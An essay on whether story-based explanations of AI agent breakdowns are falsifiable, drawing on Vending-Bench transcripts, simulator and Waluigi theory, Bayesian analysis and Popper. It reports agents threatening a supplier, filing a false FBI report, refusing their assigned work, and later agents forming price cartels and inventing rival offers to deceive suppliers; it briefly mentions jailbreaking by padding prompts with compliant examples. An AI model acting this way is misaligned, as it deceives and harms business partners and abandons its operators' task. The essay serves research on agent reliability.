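# Whether Story-Based Explanations of AI Agent Breakdowns Can Be Falsified

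## What the breakdowns look like

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, and lets the model work on it alone over many steps, sometimes through months of simulated time. Some of these runs go wrong in strange ways. For example, an agent whose job is to sell soft drinks threatens a supplier with legal destruction, or reports a two-dollar fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. One explanation is that a language model continues text, and the text of the run has come to resemble a kind of story in which things get worse. Critics answer that anyone can find a fitting story once a run is over, so the explanation is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. This dispute is hard to judge without knowing in some detail what happened in the runs.

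### How an agent runs

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To generate any kind of text, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over a huge amount of text (books, websites, forum posts, contracts, server logs) and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. After this stage, the model continues documents, so if it is given half of a complaint letter, it writes the other half. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results, until it answers questions, follows instructions and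 uses tools. Post-training changes which continuations are likely, but the model still produces one token at a time. Much of the disagreement is about how far it is still, underneath, a model that continues documents.

To make an agent, developers run a model in a loop. At each step, the software gives the model a text, called its context, that contains the task, a list of tools (send an email, check the bank balance) and the record of the run so far. The model then writes either ordinary prose or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and repeats the loop. The model's only other information about the run comes from notes it can save and look up. The context includes the model's earlier output, so an angry email it wrote on Monday is part of the text it continues on Tuesday.

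Here, a breakdown is a lasting loss of useful work in an agent's run, whatever the tone. A dramatic breakdown is one whose text shows rising alarm, threats, despair or grand claims. Both terms describe what the record of a run shows and imply nothing about whether a model feels anything.

### The vending machine

The main set of cases comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to see what goes wrong. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. It delegates physical jobs to a sub-agent, which takes written instructions and stands in for a human worker. Another model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies from real information about each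 firm, and a formula calculates each day's sales from price, product variety, weekday, season and weather.

This work is not difficult on any given day, but it is difficult to keep up for a long time. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row, and uses around 25 million tokens. At each step the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of history, very roughly 20,000 words. To keep track of anything older, it can save notes in a scratchpad and two searchable stores. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

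Two features of the setup matter for reading the transcripts. First, simulated time advances only when the agent calls a tool. A call takes between five minutes and five hours, and a separate tool skips to the next morning. Second, whenever the model writes prose without calling a tool, the software sends it the same stock sentence, telling it to continue its mission by using its tools. An agent that has given up therefore gets that sentence repeatedly, and each copy is added to its context.

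Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a mean final net worth of $2,217.93. The one human who tried the task, for five hours, reached $844.05. In its best run, Sonnet tracked its remaining stock and average daily sales, and identified that weekends were busier, a pattern the designers had built into the simulation. Its worst run sold nothing and finished with $476, the starting money less twelve daily fees. Every model had runs that derailed, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the failures and when the context filled up.

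### Four runs that went wrong

The breakdowns usually start the same way. When the agent places an order, it gets an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it treats the goods as delivered and tells the sub-agent to stock the machine. But the goods may not arrive until later that day, in which case the sub-agent reports an error. Waiting a few hours would fix the problem.

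In the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 18 simulated days, the agent made this mistake and a second one: it thought the condition for failure was ten days without sales, when it was ten days of unpaid fees. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts and an "escalation path". It wrote to an executive team that did not exist, then gave formal notice that the business was closing. The $2 fee continued. Since the agent had treated the business as closed, it described the fee as an unauthorized charge, and at message 359 it wrote a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It later calculated that the charges had totaled $24 and that $476 remained.

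From then on, the agent answered the stock reminder to continue its mission with refusals in changing forms. One was written as an entry in a federal crime database. Another was written as a notice from the laws of physics and gave the status of the business as "METAPHYSICALLY IMPOSSIBLE". The agent then wrote a stage direction in square brackets announcing complete silence, and the last message of the run, number 1,076, is empty.

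Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, checked its inventory once, before the products had arrived, and concluded that a supplier named Adrian Everett had taken its money and sent nothing. He had sent the goods. Haiku emailed him every day with harsher demands, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from thirty days to one second. The one-second notice demands $30,926.50: a refund of $272.50, $154 for 77 days of fees, and $30,500 for the destruction of the business. Much later the claim had risen to $54,520.50 and the agent was telling its sub-agent to prepare a "quantum nuclear legal intervention". (Backlund and Petersson print the one-second notice twice, once as message 1,460 and once as message 1,081. The higher number also heads an excerpt from Sonnet's best run, so it may be a copying slip. Anyone who wants to date the escalation precisely should be careful here.)

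In its worst-scoring run, OpenAI's o3-mini began with the same error about goods in transit and looked for someone who could fix it. It then started describing tool calls instead of making them. It would write that it was now using the proper tool to advance the simulation to the next day, but nothing happened because it hadn't called the tool. The software sent its reminder, the model wrote nearly the same sentence again, and this continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. The model's messages in the published excerpt are polite and show no alarm.

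Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed and that it could not go on. More than 700 messages later, it was begging for something to do, offering among other things to write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine, and asking whether it was "just a collection of algorithms". By message 1,002 it was narrating its actions in the third person, in parentheses, as an agent staring listlessly into the void who reluctantly checks its inbox. In this narration, the agent noticed that an email it had seen before was dated later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. The products had been there all along. Gemini had the sub-agent stock them and made some sales.

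| Run | Trigger | Tone | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (shortest run) | Tried to stock goods before they arrived; misread the rule for failure | Corporate emergency, then crime report, then cosmic decree | Refused to work; empty final message |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Checked inventory once, too early; blamed the supplier | Legal threats of growing extravagance | Went on threatening while the fee drained its funds |
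| o3-mini (worst-scoring run) | Took goods in transit for delivered | Flat and repetitive | Wrote out tool calls as prose for about 1,300 messages |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tried to stock goods before they arrived; declared failure | Despair, then third-person fiction | Noticed the date of an email, restocked, sold again |

The breakdowns had nearly identical triggers but differed in almost every other way. By the definitions above, o3-mini's run is a breakdown but not a dramatic one, although it wasted more messages than Sonnet's whole run contained. Haiku called its tools correctly throughout, but for a purpose that no longer made sense. Only the run that turned most openly into fiction recovered.

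A model also doesn't always fail in its characteristic style. In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent again failed to stock the machine properly, but it blamed the location for its poor sales and began researching permits, a tax number and meetings for a new site. This work was useless, but it resembled what an ordinary small-business owner might do. In a run of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent described itself as "hoping for a miracle" and down to its last few dollars, although about half of its starting money was still in the account.

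Backlund and Petersson chose their excerpts to illustrate kinds of failure and did not count how many runs turned dramatic, so it is hard to say how common this behavior was. Even a full count would give only a rough rate, because there were only five runs per model.

### Newer models

These models all date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now several generations old. Agents from the same period also behaved oddly outside the simulation. Anthropic, in partnership with Andon Labs, let a version of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model run a real shop, and the agent lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

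A case more like the vending transcripts arose while Andon Labs was developing a test for household robots. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was steering a small wheeled robot with a falling battery when the charging dock malfunctioned. The software kept sending the same instruction to dock. The first two replies calmly reported that docking had timed out with the battery at 19%, and asked for a check for obstacles. By the twenty-first loop, the model was reporting a kernel panic and ending with the computer HAL's refusal from the film *2001*. Later replies included an existential crisis, a therapy session that diagnosed the robot with "dock-dependency issues", and a musical set to a tune from *Cats*. Unlike the vending agents, this one was right about its situation, since the dock was broken, and its tone was closer to parody than panic.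 Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt.

The same model, Sonnet 4, did much worse in a different setup. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines in company offices, describes a team of agents, one of which acted as chief executive. Customers were asking for refunds, which Andon's staff handle by hand, and the staff did not respond for a while. The chief-executive agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, filled its reasoning with talk of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the annihilation of its empire, and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same style. Andon Labs observed that such language seemed to build up over time as models interacted with themselves and with each other, and that in extreme cases the agents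 stopped using their tools efficiently. Messages between agents were consistently more overblown than messages to customers. A failed attempt to reproduce a breakdown in one setup is therefore weak evidence of what the same model will do in another.

The main evidence for the models of 2026 is a successor benchmark, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over five runs. Conditions are harsher than in the original. Suppliers may try to exploit the agent, deliveries can be late, and trusted suppliers can go out of business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The models have still improved a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017 in early 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table at $15,514.70,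 with a spread of $1,074, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,181.87.

That spread is too small for any of Astra's five runs to have failed the way Sonnet's shortest one did. If one had collapsed early and finished with about the $500 it started with, the other four would have needed to average more than $19,000 to produce the same overall average. The spread would then be above $3,300 even if it is the standard error of the mean, the narrowest measure usually reported. A bout of despair with a quick recovery, or a collapse late in a profitable year, would not show up in these numbers.

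Andon Labs built its benchmark when most AIs were terrible at long-term coherence, but it now says "the best models don't struggle with this anymore", in a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. The company now worries about models that use their competence to behave badly. In a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described agents that fixed prices with competitors and invented rival offers to get lower prices from suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that this model formed fewer price cartels than its predecessors and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a return to the earlier misconduct, which the model now justified.

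Agents still misread their environment. Petersson describes how a GPT agent managing a café in Stockholm defended its opening hours by arguing that there were no sales outside them, though the café had never been open at any other time. The mistake resembles treating an order as delivered because the delivery date has come. By his account, it led to a bad recommendation, but the agent did not write to the FBI. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, quoted in Futurism, attributes the change to models having moved from a "slightly dreamy, confused state" to a fair grasp of their situation.

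Dramatic breakdowns may still occur. Andon Labs publishes scores and selected episodes, not a count of runs with escalating language, and it changed the benchmark as well as the models, so its results don't show how a 2026 model would behave in the original setup. Agents may also behave more erratically in long, open-ended deployments than in a scored simulation. Andon Labs let four models run radio stations for six months, and The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* described the results as ranging "from competent to unhinged". Still, the recent posts and talk on the vending benchmark describe cartels and deception, whereas the 2025 paper described meltdowns. This is a problem for anyone with a theory of the meltdowns, because the richest transcripts are old, few and hand-picked, and were already public when people began explaining them.

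## What the narrative explanation claims

The idea that a language model continues a story predates the vending-machine transcripts. It developed between 2022 and 2026 in a few essays about what kind of thing a language model is, none of them written to explain why an agent would fail to run a vending machine. As an explanation of breakdowns, the idea can mean several things, and the most interesting version requires more assumptions than it first appears to.

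### From simulators to the Assistant

The simulator account holds that a language model continues text as the characters and documents it learned from would, so its behavior is that of a simulated character. This view follows from an argument in *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. As the blog Astral Codex Ten presents the argument, a model trained to predict text, such as GPT, is more like a set of physical laws than an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. People who worried about advanced AI had argued throughout the 2010s over which of those three would be safest. The laws of physics determine what a person does next without sharing any of the person's goals, and a language model can likewise produce the words of a character who badly wants something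 without anything in the model wanting it. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

On the simulator account, a character's plans can fail simply because that is how such stories go. Janus's example was an ambitious villain whose hubris leads to a fatal oversight. The villain is trying to avoid mistakes, but a good predictor of stories will write the mistake anyway. Janus also warned against imagining an agent behind the characters that wants to play its roles well, since this is an extra hypothesis and Janus had seen no evidence for it. The account therefore doesn't require the model to enjoy drama or to want anything.

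*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) argues that a chatbot is closer to an improv performer, who finds out who the character is as the scene goes along, than to an actor who has studied one scripted part. At any point in a conversation, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and the model maintains a probability distribution over them, which the paper calls a superposition. Each new token makes some characters more likely and others less. An agent may therefore be playing a different character at message 1,000 from the one that started the job.

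*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on the forum LessWrong in March 2023, shifted the focus from characters to genre. Its example is a novel in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible and adds "Boo France". According to the post, the novel is probably a dystopia in which Bob secretly loves croissants and will start an uprising by the end. A model trained on many novels would predict roughly the same plot. A developer who writes such a conversation to make a chatbot dislike croissants therefore also gives some probability to the chatbot rebelling.

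The most careful statement of the simulator account is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic. It credits the account to Janus and Shanahan, among others. In this version, pre-training teaches the model a distribution over personas, which are characters based on the real people, fictional people and AI systems in the training text. Post-training then supplies evidence about one persona, the Assistant that users talk to. Training the model to give a certain answer to a question raises the probability of every hypothesis about the Assistant that predicted this answer and lowers the probability of those that predicted the opposite.

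Post-training still leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so chance and the text in the context affect which version appears in a given run. For example, people can sometimes get a model to comply with harmful requests by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. *The Persona Selection Model* explains that these examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. Predicting what an AI assistant will do therefore means asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do. Anthropic's shorter statement, *The persona selection model*, gives the core claim that post-training refines this character without fundamentally changing its nature.

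Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits account for everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, the model might have alien goals and wear the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it might be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. A separate possibility, which they call narrative agency, is that the model is simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is one character, and that story may be heading toward a bad outcome. One of their examples is a plot like that of the television series *Breaking Bad*, in which the Assistant is genuinely helpful at first and later becomes corrupt. The corruption comes from the narrative, or from an implied author, rather than from the Assistant's own plans, so studying the Assistant's psychology would not reveal the danger.

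This passage comes closest to a narrative explanation of breakdowns, but Marks and colleagues offer it as a possibility, in a discussion they describe as especially informal. They think the available observations do little to decide between the views, and they don't apply the idea to breakdowns themselves. When they mention Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to reason worse when it did, they attribute the panic to the character, since the model probably predicts that a human in the Assistant's position would express emotion.

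### What "the story changed genre" can mean

Someone who says that an agent's story has changed genre may only mean that the transcript reads like a certain kind of story. This is often true and fairly easy to check. Claude 3.5 Haiku's emails to its supplier, for example, read like a legal dispute that gets out of hand. But the resemblance doesn't show what caused Haiku to write them. Haiku falsely believed that the supplier had cheated it, and anyone who believed that would write demand letters, which have their own conventions. The false belief explains much of the transcript without reference to genre, although it doesn't explain why Haiku gave the supplier a deadline of one second.

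A persona claim is about the model as well as the text. On this account, the character producing the messages has changed, for example from a competent manager to an aggrieved litigant. The new character's traits should also show up in matters unrelated to the dispute, so a litigant would presumably be suspicious of other suppliers too. In a milder version, the character stays the same, because the Assistant was human-like from the start and human-like characters panic when they think their business is collapsing. Marks and colleagues explain emotional language in this milder way.

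The genre claim is stronger, and it is the narrative explanation in the full sense. The claim is that the model has an implicit estimate of what kind of document it is continuing, and that this estimate causes the agent's next action. "Causes" has its ordinary meaning here, so changing the estimate while keeping the facts of the business and the agent's character the same would change what the agent does.

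A genre could plausibly make a model worse at its work. The Waluigi post describes a prompt that introduces a character named Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000 and is perfectly honest. Nobody describes a real person that way, so the description is a sign of bad fiction, in which geniuses make stupid mistakes to serve the plot. The post concludes, without giving measurements, that Jane will make more mistakes than Alice, whom the prompt describes simply as smart and honest.

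Marks and colleagues report a real but very small case. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a message consisting only of the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder programmers use to mark where a user's message will go, it wrote a Python script for calling Anthropic's own service. Apparently it was continuing code rather than a conversation. An agent's context contains far more text, though, and the change from a business record to a crisis is much smaller than the change from a conversation to a program.

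The persona claim and the genre claim need not both be true. For example, a story can become a tragedy while its hero remains a careful, honest shopkeeper, which would be narrative agency. This is harder to arrange in an agent's situation than in a novel, where the novelist can ruin the shopkeeper by having a supplier run off with the money. In *Vending-Bench*, the model under test writes only the shopkeeper's part, so a tragic plot could advance only through what the agent says, does and believes. The careful shopkeeper would have to misread an email because that is what comes next in such a story, and it is then hard to distinguish him from a shopkeeper who has become careless.

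### The genre claim as a formula

A formula makes the genre claim more precise. Let g stand for a genre, such as a business log or a crisis. The model's probability for the next message is then a mixture:

p(next | context) = Σ_g p(g | context) × p(next | g, context)

The probability of a given message is a sum over genres. Each term is the probability that the document belongs to that genre, given the text so far, multiplied by the probability that a document of that genre would continue with that message. The Waluigi post states simulator theory in nearly the same form, with text-generating processes in place of genres.

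Each new message also changes the probabilities of the genres, according to Bayes' rule. If a message is twice as likely in a crisis document as in a business log, it doubles the odds that the document is a crisis document. As an invented example, suppose these are the only two genres, the odds of a crisis document start at 1 to 99, and every alarming message doubles them.

| Alarming messages so far | Odds of crisis | Probability of crisis |
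|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

Every message has the same weight, but most of the change in probability happens between the fourth message and the tenth. A run could therefore look stable for a while and then seem to change suddenly, without any single event that explains the change.

The formula alone explains nothing, because anyone can split a probability distribution into a mixture in countless ways, such as by genre, by the author's mood or by the author's handedness. In a reply under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a commenter describing a forthcoming report on simulator theory admits that this makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial" unless someone finds a reason to prefer one split. The genre claim is empirical only because it adds that the model actually computes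 something like p(g | context), for genres a person could name, and uses the result to generate what comes next.

### Why the model's own text causes no average drift

In the table, the alarming messages are given, but in an agent's run the model writes much of the text itself. Each alarming message it writes makes crisis more probable, which makes another alarming message more probable. This feedback need not create a spiral, because a model that samples from its own mixture also writes calm messages, each of which makes crisis less probable, and on average the two effects cancel exactly.

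To see why, write c for the context and x for the next message. Once x has arrived, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a genre:

p(g | c, x) = p(g | c) × p(x | g, c) / p(x | c)

The model might write many different messages. To find the average new probability, weight each message by p(x | c), the probability that the model writes it, and add up:

Σ_x p(x | c) × p(g | c, x) = p(g | c) × Σ_x p(x | g, c) = p(g | c)

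The factor p(x | c) cancels, and the probabilities of all possible messages within one genre add up to 1, so the expected probability of each genre after the next message equals its present probability. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale.

Suppose 20% of the messages in a crisis document are alarming, against 10% in a business log, and the probability of a crisis document again starts at 1%. The model then has a 10.1% chance of writing an alarming message, which raises that probability to 1.98%, and an 89.9% chance of writing a calm one, which lowers it to 0.89%. The expected probability after one message is therefore still 1%. At these rates, a run would open with seven alarming messages in a row about once in 4 million attempts.

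Longer runs barely change this. For a martingale that cannot fall below zero, the chance of ever reaching a given level is at most the starting value divided by that level. So at most 1.8% of runs ever reach the 56% in the table, and at most 1.1% reach 91%. A model that samples from its own exact mixture produces the same distribution of documents as one that picks a genre at the start, with those 1-to-99 odds, and sticks to it.

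Some runs still drift. In about one run in a hundred, the model has in effect picked a crisis, and the probability of crisis then tends to climb as messages accumulate. Someone who reads only those transcripts will see a spiral every time. Backlund and Petersson hand-picked their excerpts, so the escalation in Sonnet's or Haiku's transcript is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it may appear.

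### The Waluigi conjecture

The best-known argument that a model's own text leads it into trouble comes from the Waluigi post, named after the malicious counterpart of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's games. In the post, a luigi is the well-behaved character that developers want, and a waluigi is its opposite, typically a character who has only been pretending to behave. The post claims that training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Its reasons include that rules mostly appear in texts where somebody breaks them, and that once a character has been described in detail, describing its reverse takes little extra information.

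The post then conjectures that waluigis are attractor states, which a conversation falls into and doesn't leave. A waluigi in disguise can write anything a luigi would, so no polite message rules it out. But a single rude message rules out the luigi, because a luigi would never write it. The post concludes that every conversation will end with a waluigi if it goes on long enough. As evidence, it cites a collection of published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot switched from polite to hostile and never back.

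The asymmetry is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Commenters under the post gave a small example. Suppose that a luigi always writes A, that a waluigi writes A half the time and B half the time, and that the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds in the luigi's favor, so after ten of them the odds are 1,024 to 1. Each A also makes a later B less likely. Even in an endless conversation, the chance that a B ever appears is one half, the same as the initial probability of a waluigi. Polite messages can therefore add up to strong evidence for a luigi even though no single one is proof, which is a simple case of the no-drift result.

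The post's author replied that the objector "might be right about the maths" and later wrote that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". In the revised version, waluigis are only approximately absorbing, meaning they are hard but not impossible to leave, and repeating the same word endlessly is another such trap. The o3-mini run fits that second trap much better than it fits any kind of villain. The revised version also allows for Gemini 2.0 Flash's return from despair to selling drinks, which a strict attractor would rule out.

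### What could push a run towards crisis

If dramatic breakdowns are more common than the model's initial estimate of crisis implies, the narrative explanation needs something else that makes crisis more probable. The most obvious candidate is bad news. The no-drift result covers only text that the model samples for itself, and tool results, emails and automatic reminders come from outside. If these contain more errors and silences than an ordinary business log would, crisis becomes more probable on average. This surely matters in the vending runs, which mostly went wrong after an error message about missing stock. The agent's actions can also produce bad news. An agent that stops stocking its machine gets reports of zero sales, which make crisis still more probable. This feedback loop runs through the business and not just through the text. But if bad news contributes to the breakdowns,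 the narrative explanation accounts for only part of them, since an agent with no sense of genre would also have had to deal with the errors.

Forgetting can also push a model toward collapse. One commenter defended the attractor conjecture by giving the model a memory of only ten messages. In this variant, a waluigi that has written B once writes only B from then on. After ten As, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the luigi and can't improve, because each new A pushes an old one out of memory. Every message therefore has a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B, and after the first B the luigi never returns. Collapse is certain, but it may take very long. With a memory of twenty messages, the chance per message drops to about 1 in 2 million. With 30,000 tokens of history, forgetting would have mattered in *Vending-Bench* only if each calm message were very weak evidence of a business log. Forgetting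 could also have helped an agent recover once its alarming messages had dropped out. The failures also had no clear link to a full context.

A model may also be miscalibrated. For example, the earlier rates might hold, but an alarming message might quadruple the model's odds of crisis when it should only double them. One message would then raise the average probability of crisis from 1% to 1.19%. The probability would keep rising, and crisis would typically take over within a few hundred messages. Errors like this are plausible because in pre-training the model only predicts text that people wrote, so nothing at that stage corrects the mistakes that build up when it continues its own text.

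Post-training distorts the probabilities further, though not obviously toward disaster. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a text in which a coin flip decides whether the Assistant gets a task it prefers or one it dislikes. In one example, the model gave 88% to the preferred outcome and 1% to the other, whereas before post-training it typically gave about 50% to each. One interpretation they offer is that the model has learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. That tendency would make a story about a vending business less likely to turn into a crisis.

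Forgetting and miscalibration have little to do with stories. A model that overreacts to alarming words could spiral without representing any genre. The additions that do depend on stories concern how documents change. A business log can turn into a dispute, but it may seldom turn back. Suppose that each message in a log has a 0.5% chance of starting a dispute, and that disputes never end. After 200 messages, 63% of the documents will be disputes even if none of them started that way, and a perfectly calibrated model would reproduce that. One commenter under the Waluigi post argued that fiction has such a bias, because stories in which a good character turns out to be bad are more common than stories in which he then becomes good again.

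A story meant to turn dark, such as a tragedy with a calm opening, is a similar case. If g stands for the whole tragedy, including the opening, its probability still doesn't rise on average as the model writes. The text gets darker anyway, because the later parts of a tragedy are darker than the earlier ones. This case is the closest match to the *Breaking Bad* example, and the no-drift result doesn't rule it out, even without bad news, forgetting or miscalibration. But neither the Waluigi post nor Marks and colleagues estimate how often business records in the training text turn into crises, or how far into the record the turn comes. Without such an estimate, a story that may turn at any message, or never, is compatible with every run that Backlund and Petersson recorded, including those in which the agent only sold drinks.

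## The charge that it fits any transcript

Tragedies are not the only stories with this weakness. Critics make the same complaint about the narrative explanation as a whole, and their argument has three premises:

1. For any finished transcript, somebody can name a genre that it fits.
2. People who explain breakdowns this way choose the genre after reading how the run ended.
3. An explanation that fits every possible outcome gains support from none of them.

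If all three are true, no finished transcript supports the narrative explanation, however well the story fits. This doesn't make the explanation false. A doctor who attributes every illness to stress will sometimes be right, but a new patient with a headache is no evidence for her theory. The argument also doesn't rule out support from some other kind of experiment.

### A story for every ending

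The first premise is an old complaint about psychology. The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who attributed much of human behavior to feelings of inferiority. The case didn't seem to fit the theory, but Adler analyzed it easily, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler could now presumably add this case to the thousand.

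Popper suspected that Adler's thousand earlier cases were no better than this one. Adler had interpreted each using his theory and then counted it as further evidence for that theory. But such a case shows only that someone can interpret it that way, and Popper thought one could do this with every conceivable case. For example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save a child. An Adlerian can say the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper also described Marxists who found confirmation on every page of a newspaper, including in what the paper left out.

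Genres can be made to fit different behavior at least as easily as feelings of inferiority can. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's collapse into crime reports can be read as a tragedy, Gemini 2.0 Flash's return from despair to selling drinks as a redemption story, and o3-mini's 1,300 polite repetitions as an absurdist play. The run in which Sonnet researched permits for a new site can be read as a satire of bureaucracy, and a profitable run as a business log. If a transcript fits one genre poorly, another can be chosen. For example, no real legal dispute includes a one-second deadline, but a parody of one might.

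The mixture formula for genres is no stricter. Saying only that a model mixes genres excludes no text predictor, because every possible transcript could count as its own genre. Even a program that prints random digits would then be a mixture of genres.

The first premise is therefore true as long as nobody limits the list of genres. With a fixed list of, say, business logs, legal disputes and emergencies, the premise would be false, because o3-mini's run fits none of them well.

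Much of Popper's early work concerned demarcation, the problem of where science ends and other things begin, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The question here is somewhat different. Whether the narrative explanation counts as science matters less than how much support a transcript gives it, which is a matter of degree. Popper's emphasis on the logic of falsification also drew criticism in his later years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Some other standards are easier to apply to a case like this one.

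### Choosing the genre afterwards

Philosophers say that a theory accommodates a result if someone who already knew the result fitted the theory to it, and predicts the result if the theory came first. It isn't obvious why the order should matter, since the theory and the result are the same either way. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober proposed in 2004 that it matters because a theorist who already has the data can overfit them, building in so much detail that the theory matches accidents of the sample and then does badly on new cases. For example, a curve with enough bends will pass through any ten measurements, but it will probably miss the eleventh. Someone who predicts the eleventh measurement before seeing it can't have bent the curve to fit it.

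On this view, choosing a theory late is not a fault in itself. A successful prediction is a sign that the theorist did not overfit. It adds less when there are other good signs, such as a simple theory with few adjustable parts.

The interpreter in a genre explanation chooses the genres, how often they change, and at which messages. With a list of twenty genres and two changes in a run of 1,000 messages, there are about 3.6 billion ways to divide the run and label its parts. Many of these differ only by a message or two, but it would be surprising if none of them fit a given transcript. Even Sonnet's shortest run, which goes from corporate emergency to crime report to cosmic decree, needs two changes.

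The second premise is only half true. Janus's essay dates from 2022 and the Waluigi post from March 2023, about two years before Backlund and Petersson published their transcripts, so nobody invented the simulator account to explain those transcripts. Readers added the particular genres later. The closest thing to an earlier prediction was the Waluigi conjecture that every conversation ends with the malicious character if it goes on long enough. The o3-mini run went on for a very long time, and no malicious character appeared.

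### What a risky prediction earns

A small calculation shows what is right and wrong in the third premise. Suppose an agent's run can end in one of six ways. A person with no idea how agents behave gives each ending a probability of 1/6. An "open" theory, which can explain any ending, also gives each one 1/6. A "committed" theory gives 0.6 to a crisis and 0.08 to each of the other five.

The likelihood ratio measures how much an ending supports a theory. It is the probability of the ending under the theory divided by the probability the uninformed person gave it. Seeing the ending should multiply the odds in favor of the theory by this ratio.

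| How the run ends | Story available afterwards | Open theory | Committed theory | Factor for the open theory | Factor for the committed theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Tragedy | 1/6 | 0.60 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Despair, then recovery | Redemption story | 1/6 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Flat repetition | Absurdist play | 1/6 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Calm but useless work | Satire of bureaucracy | 1/6 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.48 |
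| Silence | Story that breaks off | 1/6 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary trading | Business log | 1/6 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.48 |

No result changes the support for the open theory. Each independent run multiplies the odds for the committed theory by 3.6 if it ends in crisis and by 0.48 if it doesn't. If six runs out of ten end in crisis, the odds rise by a factor of about 116. If only two do, they fall by a factor of about 27. At least four of the ten runs must end in crisis for the odds to rise.

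A theory can't expect to gain support just by making risky predictions, either. If all six endings really are equally likely, the average factor for the committed theory is 1/6 × 3.6 + 5/6 × 0.48, which is exactly 1.

Suppose someone holds six versions of the narrative explanation, one for each ending, and considers them equally plausible. Each version gives a probability of 0.6 to its own ending and 0.08 to each of the others. The run ends in crisis, so this person picks the crisis version and claims a factor of 3.6. But before the run, the six versions together gave a crisis a probability of 1/6 × 0.6 + 5/6 × 0.08, which is 1/6, so the narrative explanation as a whole has gained nothing. Only the ranking of its versions has changed. Assuming that one of the six is right, the probability of the crisis version has risen from 1/6 to 0.6. Similarly, Adler could learn from a new case which Adlerian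 story applied to it, but not whether his theory was true.

The weak point of the third premise is the word "fits". The committed theory also fits all six endings, in the sense that none of them refutes it. The same is true of any theory that deals in probabilities. A sunny day, for example, doesn't refute a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain. So having a story for every ending doesn't prove that the narrative explanation makes every ending equally likely. It might predict that a crisis follows three unanswered error messages in eight runs out of ten. A better objection is that the explanation, as people usually give it, comes with no probabilities. That is a fair complaint, but it shows only that the theory is unfinished, and someone could add the probabilities.

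How much an outcome supports a theory also depends on the rival theory. If a rival gave a crisis only a 2% chance and a crisis happened, that would favor the open theory over the rival by a factor of about 8. But it would equally favor any other theory that assigned the same probability to every outcome, whether or not that theory involved stories.

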